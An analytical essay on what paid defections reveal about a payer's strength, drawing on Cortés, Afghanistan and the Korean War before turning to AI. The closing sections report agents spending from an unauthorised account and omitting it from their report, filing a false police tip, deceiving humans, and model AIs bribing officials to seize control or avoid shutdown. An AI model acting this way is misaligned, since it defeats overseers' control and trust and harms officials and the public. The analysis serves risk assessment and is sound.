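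Police on the front line around Kandahar said they had not been paid for six to nine months. If a policeman earned $200 a month, the government owed him $1,200 to $1,800, which was eight to twelve times the $150 the Taliban were offering. The Taliban could offer less than Kabul owed because they only had to outbid what Kabul actually paid.

The arrears probably mattered more than the bribe. If the policeman's total stakes are $10,000, as for the Syrian soldier, and are divided in the same proportions as the Taliban commander's, S is $2,000. A $150 bribe then lowers his threshold from 0.60 to 0.585. If he stops believing that he will ever be paid, and S falls to zero, his threshold drops to 0.50 without any bribe. The $150 is also worth more to an unpaid man whose family has run out of food.

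A policeman might also take missing wages as evidence that his side was losing. The strength of that evidence depended on where the money had gone. Afghan commanders had stolen their men's pay for years, including years when the government was in no danger of falling, so missing wages were nothing new. But a policeman in a besieged outpost could not tell whether his colonel or the treasury was at fault, and either way he had less reason to expect food, ammunition or reinforcements.

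Some men refused to surrender but could not fight either. A special forces officer guarding a border crossing in Kandahar province said his unit wanted to resist because the Taliban would kill them if they gave up. Their commander ordered them not to fire, and the border police beside them surrendered at once. The unit changed into civilian clothes and fled. The contingent reward of $150 was worthless to these men because they expected to be shot after taking it, and the reward had been equally worthless to al Qaeda's foreigners in 2001.

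### Did money alone persuade anyone?

Few if any recipients in these conflicts seem to have gone over to the payer for money alone. In 2001 the Americans also had bombers or, before those arrived, the prospect of them, and in 2021 the Taliban were helped by the American withdrawal. Cortés was in the weakest position, outnumbered five to one, and gold probably helped him more than dollars helped the Americans or the Taliban. Even so, he had Montezuma in his power, and his rival's own men disliked their commander.

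A man who took money to join might have joined without it. If his estimate is already above his threshold, he will join for nothing, but he can still ask for $150 first. Bacha had watched his side retreat for three months before he asked about the price. Some of those who "just wanted the money" in 2020 may have been in the same position, since they were bargaining at about the time the Americans agreed to leave.

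Larger payments didn't bring better results either. On Fury's figures, the Americans and British spent twenty times as much per man at Tora Bora as the Taliban were offering near Kandahar, and got much less for it. This is partly because storming a mountain is dangerous, while handing over a rifle may be the safest thing a man can do if he trusts the people he hands it to. But the low price near Kandahar also fits an Afghan army that, by the summer of 2021, had stopped expecting to win and needed very little persuading.

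Money could also fail when the payer appeared strong. Narváez had five times as many soldiers as Cortés when Velázquez de León visited his camp in his gold chains. Narváez offered to make Velázquez de León his second in command and paraded his troops and artillery for him. Velázquez de León replied that it would be treason to desert the man to whom he had sworn obedience, and went back to Cortés's smaller army.

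Studying payers who won makes money look more persuasive than it was. Suppose there are 100 strong contenders and 100 weak ones, and that money makes no difference: the strong win 70 percent of the time and the weak 30 percent, whether or not they pay. Strong contenders can more easily afford to pay, so 80 of them do, compared with 40 of the weak. Of the 100 winners, 68 paid, so a historian who reads only about winners will find bribery behind most victories. Even with the losers included, contenders who paid won 57 percent of the time and those who didn't won 40 percent, although the money did nothing. Among threatened rulers the bias ran the other way, because they paid out of weakness.

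The surviving accounts add to the problem because they come from the winning side. One of Cortés's soldiers described how well the gold had worked, and American officials described what their cash had bought. Narváez also offered payment, a bounty of 2,000 pesos and a command, but few people remember either offer. If the rain had soaked the thatched roof of his temple more thoroughly, it might not have caught fire. He might then have won, and his offers might now be cited as payments that worked.

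## What a paid defection tells onlookers

When an officer went over to Cortés or the Taliban, the colleagues he left behind had to decide whether to follow him. They may have had no offer themselves, but they saw a man who perhaps knew more than they did choose a side. How much they could infer from his choice depended on how much the payer gave him for it.

A defector must have believed that the payer's chance of winning was at least as high as his threshold. With the Taliban commander's stakes, that threshold is 0.60 if he defects unpaid and 0.50 if he is paid $50,000. For $300,000 he would join a payer who was certain to lose, so onlookers can learn nothing about his beliefs from his defection.

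To turn these minimums into an estimate, the onlooker has to consider what the official might have believed. Suppose the onlooker thinks the official's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and trusts it to be accurate. Then, before he sees what the official does, he gives the payer an even chance.

| Offer to the official | Lowest belief at which he defects | Onlooker's estimate if he defects | Onlooker's estimate if he stays |
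|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| $50,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| $300,000 | 0 | 0.50 | nobody stays |

The more the official was known to have been paid, the less his change of sides should impress onlookers. A larger offer also does the payer more harm if the official refuses it and others hear about it.

Cash matters less when the defector has more to lose. If all the stakes are ten times larger, $300,000 lowers the threshold only to 0.54, and a defection still raises the onlooker's estimate to 0.77. A reward contingent on victory also weakens the evidence less than cash does, because it is worthless if the payer loses. With the original stakes, promising an extra $300,000 on victory lowers the threshold to 0.375, and the onlooker's estimate after a defection is 0.69, compared with 0.50 for cash.

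*Moral Inversion* (2026) finds a similar effect when people gain something by publicly endorsing an account of events. Under its main condition, a larger gain makes people more likely to agree on a false account. It also makes any agreement less reliable as evidence for onlookers, even if they understand the incentives and reason correctly. Outside that condition, the result can reverse because people who infer less from endorsements may keep learning from other evidence, but a large enough increase in the gain restores the original result.

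### The price of a presidential visit

Malis and Smith (2024), in *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*, apply this reasoning to leaders who buy a show of support from abroad. The host of a diplomatic visit is the payer, the foreign leader who visits her is the recipient, and a rival who might try to overthrow her is the onlooker. The game runs as follows:

1. The host and the foreign leader bargain over a concession that she will make if he visits.
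2. He receives private evidence of her strength, which is the chance that she would survive an attempt to remove her. Then he visits or stays away. A visit costs him time and money, and if she falls afterwards, his reputation suffers and he may lose the concession.
3. The rival sees whether the visit happens. He tries to remove her if his chance of success is worth the cost to him.

The foreign leader visits only if his evidence about the host is good enough, and a larger concession makes him willing to accept weaker evidence. Malis and Smith conclude that a visit granted for a small concession shows especially high confidence in the host.

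Their formulas show how quickly the effect fades. Suppose the rival at first thinks every level of host strength is equally likely, and the foreign leader's evidence is as informative as ten tosses of a coin whose chance of landing heads equals the host's strength. A visit costs the foreign leader $1 million, and if the host falls, the foreign leader loses the concession and suffers $10 million of damage to his reputation.

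| Concession | Chance of a visit | Host's strength, in the rival's view, after a visit | Host's strength, in the rival's view, after no visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 20% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| $2.9 million | 50% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| $6.0 million | 80% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| $10.3 million | 100% | 0.50 | no such case |

If the rival can watch the negotiations, the host should offer nothing. Without a deal, her risk of losing power is 25 percent. Any of the first three deals raises it to 28 or 29 percent on average, because the harm from being snubbed outweighs the benefit of a visit. Visits therefore never happen in the fully open version of the model.

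When negotiations are private, a rival who sees no visit can't tell whether the foreign leader refused or never wanted anything. If the rival thinks a deal was unlikely in the first place, the absence of a visit barely hurts the host. If he also learns the price whenever a visit takes place, the $2.9 million deal cuts the host's risk from 25 percent to about 22 percent, slightly better than any other deal in the table.

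Hiding the size of the concession as well makes the host worse off. She could then offer more than the rival expects, which would make a visit more likely without making it less impressive. The rival foresees this and assumes a larger concession, which gives the host a reason to offer even more. If she cares only about keeping power, the concession grows until the foreign leader would visit anyone, and the rival learns nothing from the visit. A host who could prove that she had conceded little would therefore want to do so.

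Leaders bargain this way. In 2016 Ilham Aliyev, the president of Azerbaijan, wanted a private meeting with Barack Obama, and American officials asked him to release political prisoners. He released two and got a meeting with the vice president.

An earlier study by Malis and Smith (2020), *State Visits and Leader Survival*, found that leaders who had a visit with the US president were much less likely to lose office that year. The difference was greatest when the visit was least expected. This fits the idea that rivals learn from visits, but a well-informed president would choose leaders who were going to survive anyway.

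### Public defections and hidden payments

A payer gains most when onlookers see the defection but don't suspect the payment. On the earlier figures, an onlooker who thinks an official defected without being paid raises his estimate to 0.80, although the official may have taken $300,000 without believing that the payer was strong.

Secretly paid defections are less convincing evidence of the payer's strength once onlookers know that such payments are made. Suppose the payer secretly offers $300,000 to half of the officials and nothing to the rest. All of those with an offer defect, but only 40 percent of the rest do, so five defectors in seven took the money. An onlooker who can't tell them apart has to give defections out of conviction the same weight as bought ones, and should raise his estimate of the payer's strength only to 0.59 when he sees a defection. Even if only one official in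 ten gets a secret offer, the estimate rises only to 0.73.

A reward can cast doubt on a defector's motives even if he never sought it, as happened to one North Korean pilot. In April 1953, during the Korean War, the Americans offered $50,000 to any pilot who delivered a modern Soviet-made jet, and another $50,000 to the first who did. On September 21, two months after the armistice, Lieutenant No Kum-Sok landed a MiG-15 near Seoul. He had never heard of the offer, according to Kadena Air Base's *The MiG-15 and the Kadena Connection*, but early press reports said he had defected for the money, according to The Washington Times (2015).

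American officials wanted the world to see No as a man of principle. Two days after the landing, Under Secretary of State Walter Bedell Smith told President Eisenhower that he would try to have No reject the $100,000 as a matter of conviction, and that a private committee would then give him support worth the same amount (*Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, 1953). Other officials had concluded that rewards for planes were counterproductive as propaganda because they negated ideological motives.

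By October the plan was for No to refuse the reward publicly and receive part of it in secret. Allison, the ambassador in Tokyo, objected in *The Ambassador in Japan (Allison) to the Department of State* (1953). He doubted that No could keep up the story with so many reporters interested, and warned that news of a secret payment "would make us look ridiculous". He was probably right about the risk. Although No had in fact come without knowing about the money, few people would have believed that once the staged refusal was exposed.

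According to Friedman's *Operation Moolah*, the government finally put the money in a trust that paid $250 a month to No. He later said that defecting had an 80 percent chance of failure. He also thought that North Korean pilots would not have trusted the offer or known what a dollar could buy. An onlooker who knew all this could have taken the flight as strong evidence of conviction despite the reward. The flight was weak evidence of who would win the war, since the fighting had stopped.

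The offer also gave communist commanders a reason to suspect their own pilots, which was one of its aims. Their MiGs stayed on the ground for eight days after the Americans announced the offer, though Friedman notes that the weather may have been the cause.

Eisenhower doubted that No's example would bring in anyone else. In the State Department's *The President to the Under Secretary of State (Smith)* (1953), he said that the communists punished defectors by torturing their families, a deterrent unrelated to money. A pilot could be sure that No was sincere and still not follow him, out of fear for his parents.

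Some onlookers may not discount a paid act at all. In mock-trial experiments, telling jurors that an informant had received leniency or a reward for testifying did not change their verdicts. In one experiment, jurors attributed the informant's decision to testify almost entirely to his character. A payer facing onlookers like these would have less reason to hide the payment.

### When onlookers see the money

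An onlooker who sees the payment learns about the payer as well as the defector. The payer may be rich, or he may badly need the man. Suppose an official changes sides for $150,000, and his willingness to defect at that price raises the onlooker's estimate that the payer's side will win from 0.50 to 0.65. If winners are twice as likely as losers to pay that much, the estimate should rise further, to 0.79. If they are half as likely, it should fall to 0.48, slightly below the original 0.50.

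The last two figures assume that the official inferred nothing from the offer himself. If he took it as a sign of the payer's strength, his decision to join already reflects that, and an onlooker who adds the offer as separate evidence counts it twice.

### The surrender at Herat

The Taliban took Herat, Afghanistan's third-largest city, on August 12, 2021. Abdul Rahman Rahman, a deputy interior minister, was among the officials who ended up in their custody. The Press Herald reported that an officer of his ministry in Kabul said he was ashamed. "I'm just a small person, I'm not that big," the officer said. "If he does that, what should I do?"

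The officer assumed Rahman had chosen to surrender, but the evidence is mixed. The Press Herald describes a negotiated deal and mentions no payment to him. The National's *Taliban detain veteran commander known as the Lion of Herat* (2021) reports that the Taliban promised not to harm officials who surrendered. Amu TV's *Two Years Since Fall of Republic* says the Taliban seized Rahman and others who had taken refuge at an army base, in circumstances that remain unclear.

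If Rahman accepted a promise of safety, his surrender is little evidence of whether he expected the Taliban to win the war. They were already in the city, so he might have been killed that night if he had refused, whoever won later. If they captured him, his capture is no evidence of what he expected.

People in Herat suspected a hidden bargain at once. A law student there, quoted in JURIST's *Afghanistan dispatches* (2021), said the city had fallen in three hours and took the speed of the Taliban's conquests as a sign of a secret agreement with leading politicians. Ismail Khan, the warlord whose militia helped defend the city, still blamed "complex conspiracies and political deal-making" in Afghanistan International's *Taliban Rule Validates Resistance Against Group, Says Afghan Leader* (2025). He has an obvious interest in that explanation, and a city can also fall that quickly because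 its defenders all expect to lose.

If the officer in Kabul had known for certain that Rahman was bribed, he could have ignored the surrender as evidence of what Rahman believed, but the government would still have lost Herat. In the earlier contest for a capital with five garrisons, where each of the other four commanders had an even chance of joining, buying the fifth commander raised the payer's chance of winning from 31 to 69 percent. An official with a threshold of 60 percent should then join without being paid, even if he knows that the fifth commander cared only about the money.

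*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004) separates these two kinds of influence in a model of speculators attacking a currency. One large trader moves first, and many small traders watch him. The central bank's strength is the share of trading power that must be used against it before it gives up its fixed exchange rate. In the cases that matter, this share is between 0 and 1. Suppose the large trader holds 20 percent of the trading power, and attacking costs 40 percent of what a successful attack would bring in.

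If the large trader is far better informed than the small traders, they follow him blindly. His attack then brings down any bank that could fall, and if he holds back, nobody else attacks. His size makes no difference in this case. If he is far worse informed, they learn nothing from him about the bank, but they know that his 20 percent is committed if he attacks. Banks with a strength of up to 0.68 then give in, compared with 0.48 if he holds back.

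Under one interpretation of the model, a bribed defector resembles the badly informed trader. Onlookers can't tell from his defection what he knows, but they can count the men he brings or takes away. A commander who handed over a city would therefore influence them much more in this way than a deputy minister with no troops.

What happened around Herat fits this explanation. The neighbouring province of Ghor fell the next day, and its former governor told Amu TV that the province had been short of weapons and collapsed when the western zone did. *Afghan soldiers seek Taliban amnesty after fall of Herat* describes thousands of soldiers, nearly all in civilian clothes, crowding around the governor's office in Herat on August 14 to ask for letters of amnesty. The Taliban were inside writing down names, so the soldiers didn't need to guess what Rahman had believed.

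Suspicion of secret deals makes each defection weaker evidence of what the defector believed, but it can still help the payer because it also makes loyal officers doubt that their colleagues will fight. One of the special forces officers who fled the Kandahar border crossing said that if he had stayed, "I would have been sold to the Taliban by my own government." In the contest for the capital, the payer's chance of winning without the fifth commander rises from 0.4 to 31 percent if each of the others becomes 50 percent likely to join instead of 10 percent, whether out of conviction or for cash.

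## What lavish spending by an AI would reveal

The payers described so far were people, parties or governments. As of December 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have paid an official on its own initiative. But AI systems already buy things, hire workers and occasionally spend funds without permission, so officials have reason to work out in advance what a lavish offer from an AI would mean.

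### What AI systems buy and whom they hire

Most spending by AI systems is shopping that a person approves. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, pay for things on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment, so the agent never receives the real one.

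Under these rules, an agent can spend lavishly only if its user does. That may change, because OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely and set only limits on spending, categories or periods. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks the approvals will not and should not last, since an agent that needs them is merely "a faster checkout button". But Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

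A few agents have much more freedom. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. At a café the company also runs, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers, according to Fortune (2026).

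These agents still rely on people. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay. After one of them had received months of warnings and extra training, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the advice and carried it out.

Agents can also hire strangers for errands such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package. RentAHuman, a marketplace for this work, advertises more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments in escrow until the job is done. The jobs are mostly short, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). People can post tasks there too, so a worker may not know whether his client is a person or a program.

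*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how an OpenAI research model, while trying to finish a programming task in June 2026, paid fees with test tokens from an account it had no permission to use. The tokens had almost no cash value, and according to the logs, this was part of the model's reason for thinking the spending acceptable. The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later in an audit. The model spent freely because the money seemed worthless and the task still had to be done, so an observer would have been wrong to take the spending as a sign of strength or fear.

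The known cases in which agents have dealt with officials unasked don't involve payment. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to (Cross 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In a British government test, an agent invented online identities to trick a person into approving malicious code. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of that test. Judging by these cases, an AI is more likely to lie to an official than to offer him money.

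### Whose money it is

Any money an AI spends legally belongs to someone else. AI systems have no legal personality in the United States, so an AI's wallet cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*. The owner may be a user, a company or the victim of a theft, and may want the money back from an official who accepts it.

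It is less clear who is responsible for how an agent spends. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Wagman adds that no rule determines who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending limit but ignores what its user wanted.

Courts are unlikely to let the people behind an agent disown it. In the United States, an electronic agent can bind its principal, the person or company it acts for, although courts have some room to decide when. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) also describes a recent California law that stops a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Digital Bytes' *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* discusses a case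 in which Singapore's Court of Appeal treated trading programs as tools of the people who ran them. A company whose agent had tried to bribe an official would therefore have good reason to find out what happened, and the official's institution should ask it to investigate.

Several parties can usually stop an AI's payment. With OpenAI's wallet, the user can refuse approval, and the card network has to issue a number for each payment. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, and the companies that issue the main dollar-linked digital currencies can freeze those too. A payment from an AI is often easier to reverse than the CIA's bundles of cash were.

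The official also breaks the law by accepting the payment. The US federal bribery statute makes it a crime for a public official to corruptly take anything of value in return for being influenced, with no exception for payers that are not people.

### Paid helpers in AI-safety writing

Writers on AI safety have long expected that misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with people's, would recruit human helpers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no more capable than humans could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. He expected them to win allies through manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises. For example, they might say "We're probably going to end up in charge somehow" and promise their allies better treatment afterwards. They might also give allies valuable inventions or advice on making money, in return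 for help avoiding shutdown.

The promise of better treatment is a contingent reward, and the inventions are an up-front payment. Karnofsky's imagined AI also states its chances, which takes no resources and so is poor evidence of them. He does not discuss what a helper should infer from the inventions.

The idea reappears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where a fictional escaped AI gets people to work for it, some of them without knowing what they are working for. For these unwitting helpers, the money is only an inducement and not evidence of who will win, because they don't know there is a contest.

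An official asked by an AI to betray his government would know the AI and the government were in a contest. Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to a revolutionary population that avoids doomed attacks and behaves well until it has a real chance of winning. If he is right, an AI would approach officials openly only when it was ready to win or could not wait any longer.

### What a kept dollar is worth to an AI

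The calculation that follows is original, its numbers are assumptions, and nobody has tested it. It starts from what an AI gives up by spending a dollar, which is whatever the dollar could have done for it later. Suppose a dollar that the AI keeps is worth:

- 0.1 if the AI takes control, because it can then get most things without paying
- 0 if humans shut the AI down
- 1 if the present order lasts and the AI goes on operating within it

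An AI doesn't know which of these will happen, so the sacrifice is an average, weighted by the probabilities it gives them.

| What the AI mainly expects | Chance of taking control | Chance of shutdown | Chance that the present order lasts | Given up per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Shutdown | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

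Spending $1 million costs the AI that expects no change the equivalent of $810,000, the one that expects control $140,000, and the one that expects shutdown $55,000. Lavish spending therefore suggests that the AI expects the present order, or at least its own place in it, to end soon, but barely indicates whether it expects control or shutdown. Spence's condition requires the signal to cost the stronger payer less, but here a dollar costs the stronger AI, the one that expects control, more than twice as much as it costs the AI that expects shutdown.

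The spending can still change an official's estimate a good deal. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that an AI expects no change, a 10 percent chance that it expects control and a 10 percent chance that it expects shutdown, and he trusts its expectations to be accurate. He then puts its chance of taking control at 17.5 percent. If it offers him $50,000, which it would do only if it expected control or shutdown, his estimate rises to 47.5 percent, and his estimate of the chance of shutdown rises by the same amount.

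With the Taliban commander's stakes, 47.5 percent is just short of the 50 percent at which $50,000 would win him over. But he may have overestimated the chance of control by treating it as equally likely as shutdown. Companies routinely retire AI models, and no AI has yet taken control of a country. If he starts with a 5 percent chance that the AI expects control and a 15 percent chance that it expects shutdown, the offer raises his estimate of a takeover only from 13 to 26 percent.

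A very wasteful offer is clearer evidence that the AI faces shutdown. An AI will pay only if each dollar brings it more than it gives up by spending that dollar. Offering $1 million to a clerk who can do little for it might bring a benefit of 0.1 per dollar. That is worthwhile for an AI that is about to lose and gives up 0.055 per dollar, but not for one that is about to win and gives up 0.14. On these values, an AI that is about to lose has almost no reason to be careful with money, while one that is about to win has some.

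### A comparison with interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make a similar argument about savers in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. AI that shares human aims might make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year, while AI that does not share them might cause human extinction. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead, so either expectation should raise long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report the same conclusion from a later version of the paper.

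In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, expected growth and the yearly risk of extinction. If impatience is 1 percent and people expect growth of 2 percent and no extinction, the rate is 3 percent. It rises to 13 percent if they expect growth of 12 percent, or to about 13 percent if they still expect growth of 2 percent but see a 10 percent risk of extinction each year. An investor who knew only the interest rate could not tell whether people expected a boom or a catastrophe. Similarly, an official who knew only how much an AI was spending could hardly tell whether it was close to gaining control or close to being shut down.

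Share prices might help the investor, because good and bad AI outcomes can move them in different directions, although Chow and colleagues warn that their overall movement is ambiguous. An official likewise needs evidence other than the spending, and it must be more common before a takeover than before a shutdown.

The evidence on interest rates is mixed, and the objections bear on an AI's spending too. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates preceded faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. But Andrews and Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have expected neither a boom nor a catastrophe, or they may have responded to either prospect by saving more.

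Some theory supports the second explanation. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, transformative AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In general, people who expect a richer world may still save more if they fear losing out in it themselves.

An AI that expects to win may hoard money for a similar reason. The three-outcome calculation leaves out a long struggle in which the AI would need to buy electricity, equipment and allies. Suppose an AI sees a 60 percent chance of taking control quickly, a 30 percent chance of a long struggle, and a 5 percent chance each of shutdown and no change. If a kept dollar is worth 3 during the struggle, spending one now costs the AI 1.01, more than it costs the AI that expects no change. Lavish spending would then be evidence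 against this kind of strength, and thrift would not be a reason for the AI's opponents to feel safer.

A market rate also combines the views of many investors with money at stake, whereas an AI's spending reflects only its own view. An AI that wrongly expects to take control will spend the same way as one that expects it correctly.

### Does a dominant AI need officials?

How much an AI would pay an official depends on how much he can help it, as well as on what each dollar costs it. An AI that is nearly certain to win may have little use for him. Suppose control is worth as much to an AI as $100 million under the present order. An official might raise a dominant AI's chance of control by one percentage point, which is worth $1 million to it. At a cost of 0.14 per dollar, it would pay him at most about $7 million. If the same official could delay a shutdown, he might raise a desperate AI's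 chance by ten points, which is worth $10 million. At 0.055 per dollar, that AI would pay up to about $180 million.

Given this arithmetic, desperation looks like a much better explanation for a very large offer. There is also a little experimental evidence that trouble changes how AI agents behave. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by AI agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose and how often, and some of these choices were harmful. However, a simulated business losing money is very different from an AI trying to survive, and the result concerns the agents' use of tools, not bribes to officials.

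A desperate AI may be unable to pay, though. If it has access to only $2 million, an offer of $5 million must have come from the dominant AI, the only other possible source in this example. The official would need to know roughly how much each AI could spend, and its developer or bank is more likely to know that than he is.

A dominant AI may also pay an official it doesn't need, because he can save it time or prevent damage. If his cooperation would end the struggle a week early, and each day of fighting destroys $2 million in power stations and computers the AI would otherwise keep, it would pay up to $14 million for that alone. An attacker who would rather pay a garrison than storm the city has the same motive. But an AI whose strength is already obvious might make no offer, as in countersignalling.

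An open offer also risks exposure. In a simple example, half of the officials who receive an offer report it, and a report leads to the AI's shutdown. An AI with a 20 percent chance of eventually taking control if it stays hidden would then make the offer only if an acceptance raised that chance above 40 percent. If its chance while hidden is only 2 percent, raising it above 4 percent is enough. A report is no threat to an AI that humans can no longer shut down. So open offers should come mainly from AIs that are very strong or have almost no chance of taking control, while those in between stay hidden. In the model of the ruler under attack, by contrast, the ruler of middling strength acted.

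An AI's need for help suggests that a large offer comes from desperation, the difficulty of funding one suggests dominance, and the risk of exposure is consistent with both. AIs facing retirement are far more common than AIs about to seize power, so desperation seems the better guess if an official knows only that the offer is large. That guess is weak, and a visible loss of control over the AI, such as a failed attempt to shut it down, should easily outweigh it.

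### When other values change the conclusion

The values of 0.1, 0 and 1 are guesses, and the conclusion depends on them. Here are the sacrifices for five sets of values, with the probabilities unchanged.

| Worth of a kept dollar after a takeover, a shutdown or no change | Cost if the AI expects control | Cost if it expects shutdown | Cost if it expects no change | What lavish spending suggests |
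|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, 1 | 0.14 | 0.055 | 0.81 | Control or shutdown |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Control or shutdown |
| 0.8, 0, 1 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.88 | Shutdown |
| 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.165 | 0.505 | 0.86 | Control |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The cost of spending a dollar for an AI that expects control, minus the cost for one that expects shutdown, is always 0.85 times the difference between a dollar's value after a takeover and its value after a shutdown. If money is worth the same in both cases, spending is no evidence of which outcome the AI expects.

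Money could keep most of its value after a takeover. An AI might gain control quietly, through people who depend on it, and leave banks, courts and markets in place. It might also face rival AIs that it had to pay or outbid. In the model in Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the wealth that households hold when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labor they control afterwards, so they have a strong reason to build up wealth beforehand. If an AI had a similar reason, a dollar might be worth 0.8 to it after a takeover. It would then spend almost as reluctantly as an AI that expected no change, and lavish spending would suggest that it expected to be shut down.

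Lavish spending is instead a sign of strength if money is still useful to an AI after its own shutdown. The AI's goals may concern something that outlives it, such as a project, a cause or a later model that it expects to share its aims. If money has a value of 0.5 after shutdown, the AI facing shutdown gives up about three times as much per dollar spent as the AI that expects control. It therefore has more reason to hold on to its money, as a dictator with an account abroad does.

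Lavish spending is not evidence of what an AI expects to happen if the AI has no use for the money in any outcome. This is the case closest to the present record. An agent with a budget may value finishing its task but not the money left over, and the OpenAI model spent test tokens on roughly that basis. If such an agent offered an official $50,000 to speed up a permit, he should worry about its owner's instructions, but he would have no reason to think that the agent expected to rule him or to disappear.

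Before drawing any conclusion from the size of an AI's offer, an official or his institution should ask what the AI would otherwise have done with the money. If it has been saving for months and suddenly spends everything, the change is informative, because saving shows that it had some use for money. If it gets a new allowance every morning, a large offer may mean only that the allowance is large.

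### What the money is worth to the official

If an AI's lavish spending suggests that the present order may be about to end, the official should ask what dollars will buy afterwards. The AI gives the money away freely because it may soon be useless to both of them.

Shutdown makes money worthless to the AI, but the official can still spend the bribe unless his government confiscates it. An offer of $50,000 to a man with the Taliban commander's stakes is one case to consider.

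| What happens to the $50,000 | His threshold belief |
|---|---|
| Keeps its full value whoever wins | 0.50 |
| Loses nine-tenths of its value if the AI wins | 0.55 |
| Loses nine-tenths if the AI wins, and has an 80 percent chance of confiscation if it loses | 0.59 |

Without any money his threshold would be 0.60, so in the last case the bribe has almost no effect as an inducement. An official whose estimate of the chance of a takeover had risen to 47.5 percent would join for about $62,500 if he could be sure of keeping and using the money, but in the last case he would need about $410,000.

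An AI that understood this would offer a helper something that would keep its value, such as safety for his family after a takeover. He would have to judge whether the AI would keep its promise once it no longer needed him, and there is no record yet of how AIs have treated such helpers.

### A human behind the account

An official who receives such an offer should first doubt that it came from an AI acting on its own behalf. Anyone can pose as an AI in a message. A swindler might want the official's bank details, a foreign intelligence service might want leverage over him, and his own government might be testing his honesty.

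Payers who seemed rich and exotic have turned out to be police before. In the FBI's Abscam operation, which became public in 1980, agents posing as representatives of a wealthy Arab sheikh offered money to American politicians. Some recipients took $50,000 in cash. Courts convicted one senator and six members of the House. Although the money was real, the FBI had invented the sheikh, so anything a congressman inferred from the cash about the sheikh's power was wrong.

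The possibility that a human is paying greatly weakens the evidence effect. Suppose the official from the earlier example thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a person is behind the offer, and that an offer from a person would be no evidence about the AI's prospects. His estimate of a takeover then rises from 17.5 percent to 20.5 percent, rather than to 47.5 percent. Even if he thinks a human payer and an AI are equally likely, it rises only to 32.5 percent.

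A person might also be directing a real AI. A general planning a coup could use an agent to approach officers, or a company could use one to approach regulators. The officials would then need to judge the strength of the general or the company, and the AI's expectations about its own future would be irrelevant. The person directing the AI would have a reason to conceal his role if officials feared the AI more than they feared him.

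An AI could also hide that it is the one paying. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, its GPT-4 model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve an online puzzle meant to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Researchers set up the test and helped carry it out. An official could similarly take money from an AI that he believes is a human lobbyist, and never consider what a payment from an AI would mean.

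An official can rarely tell from conversation who is paying, since a person can use a chatbot to write his messages and an AI can imitate a person. Proof that the payer controls a large account shows only that the money exists. The official's institution can learn more by asking the bank who owns the account, asking the AI's developer to check its logs, and asking other departments whether they have received the same offer, since multiple offers from one payer count largely as one piece of evidence.

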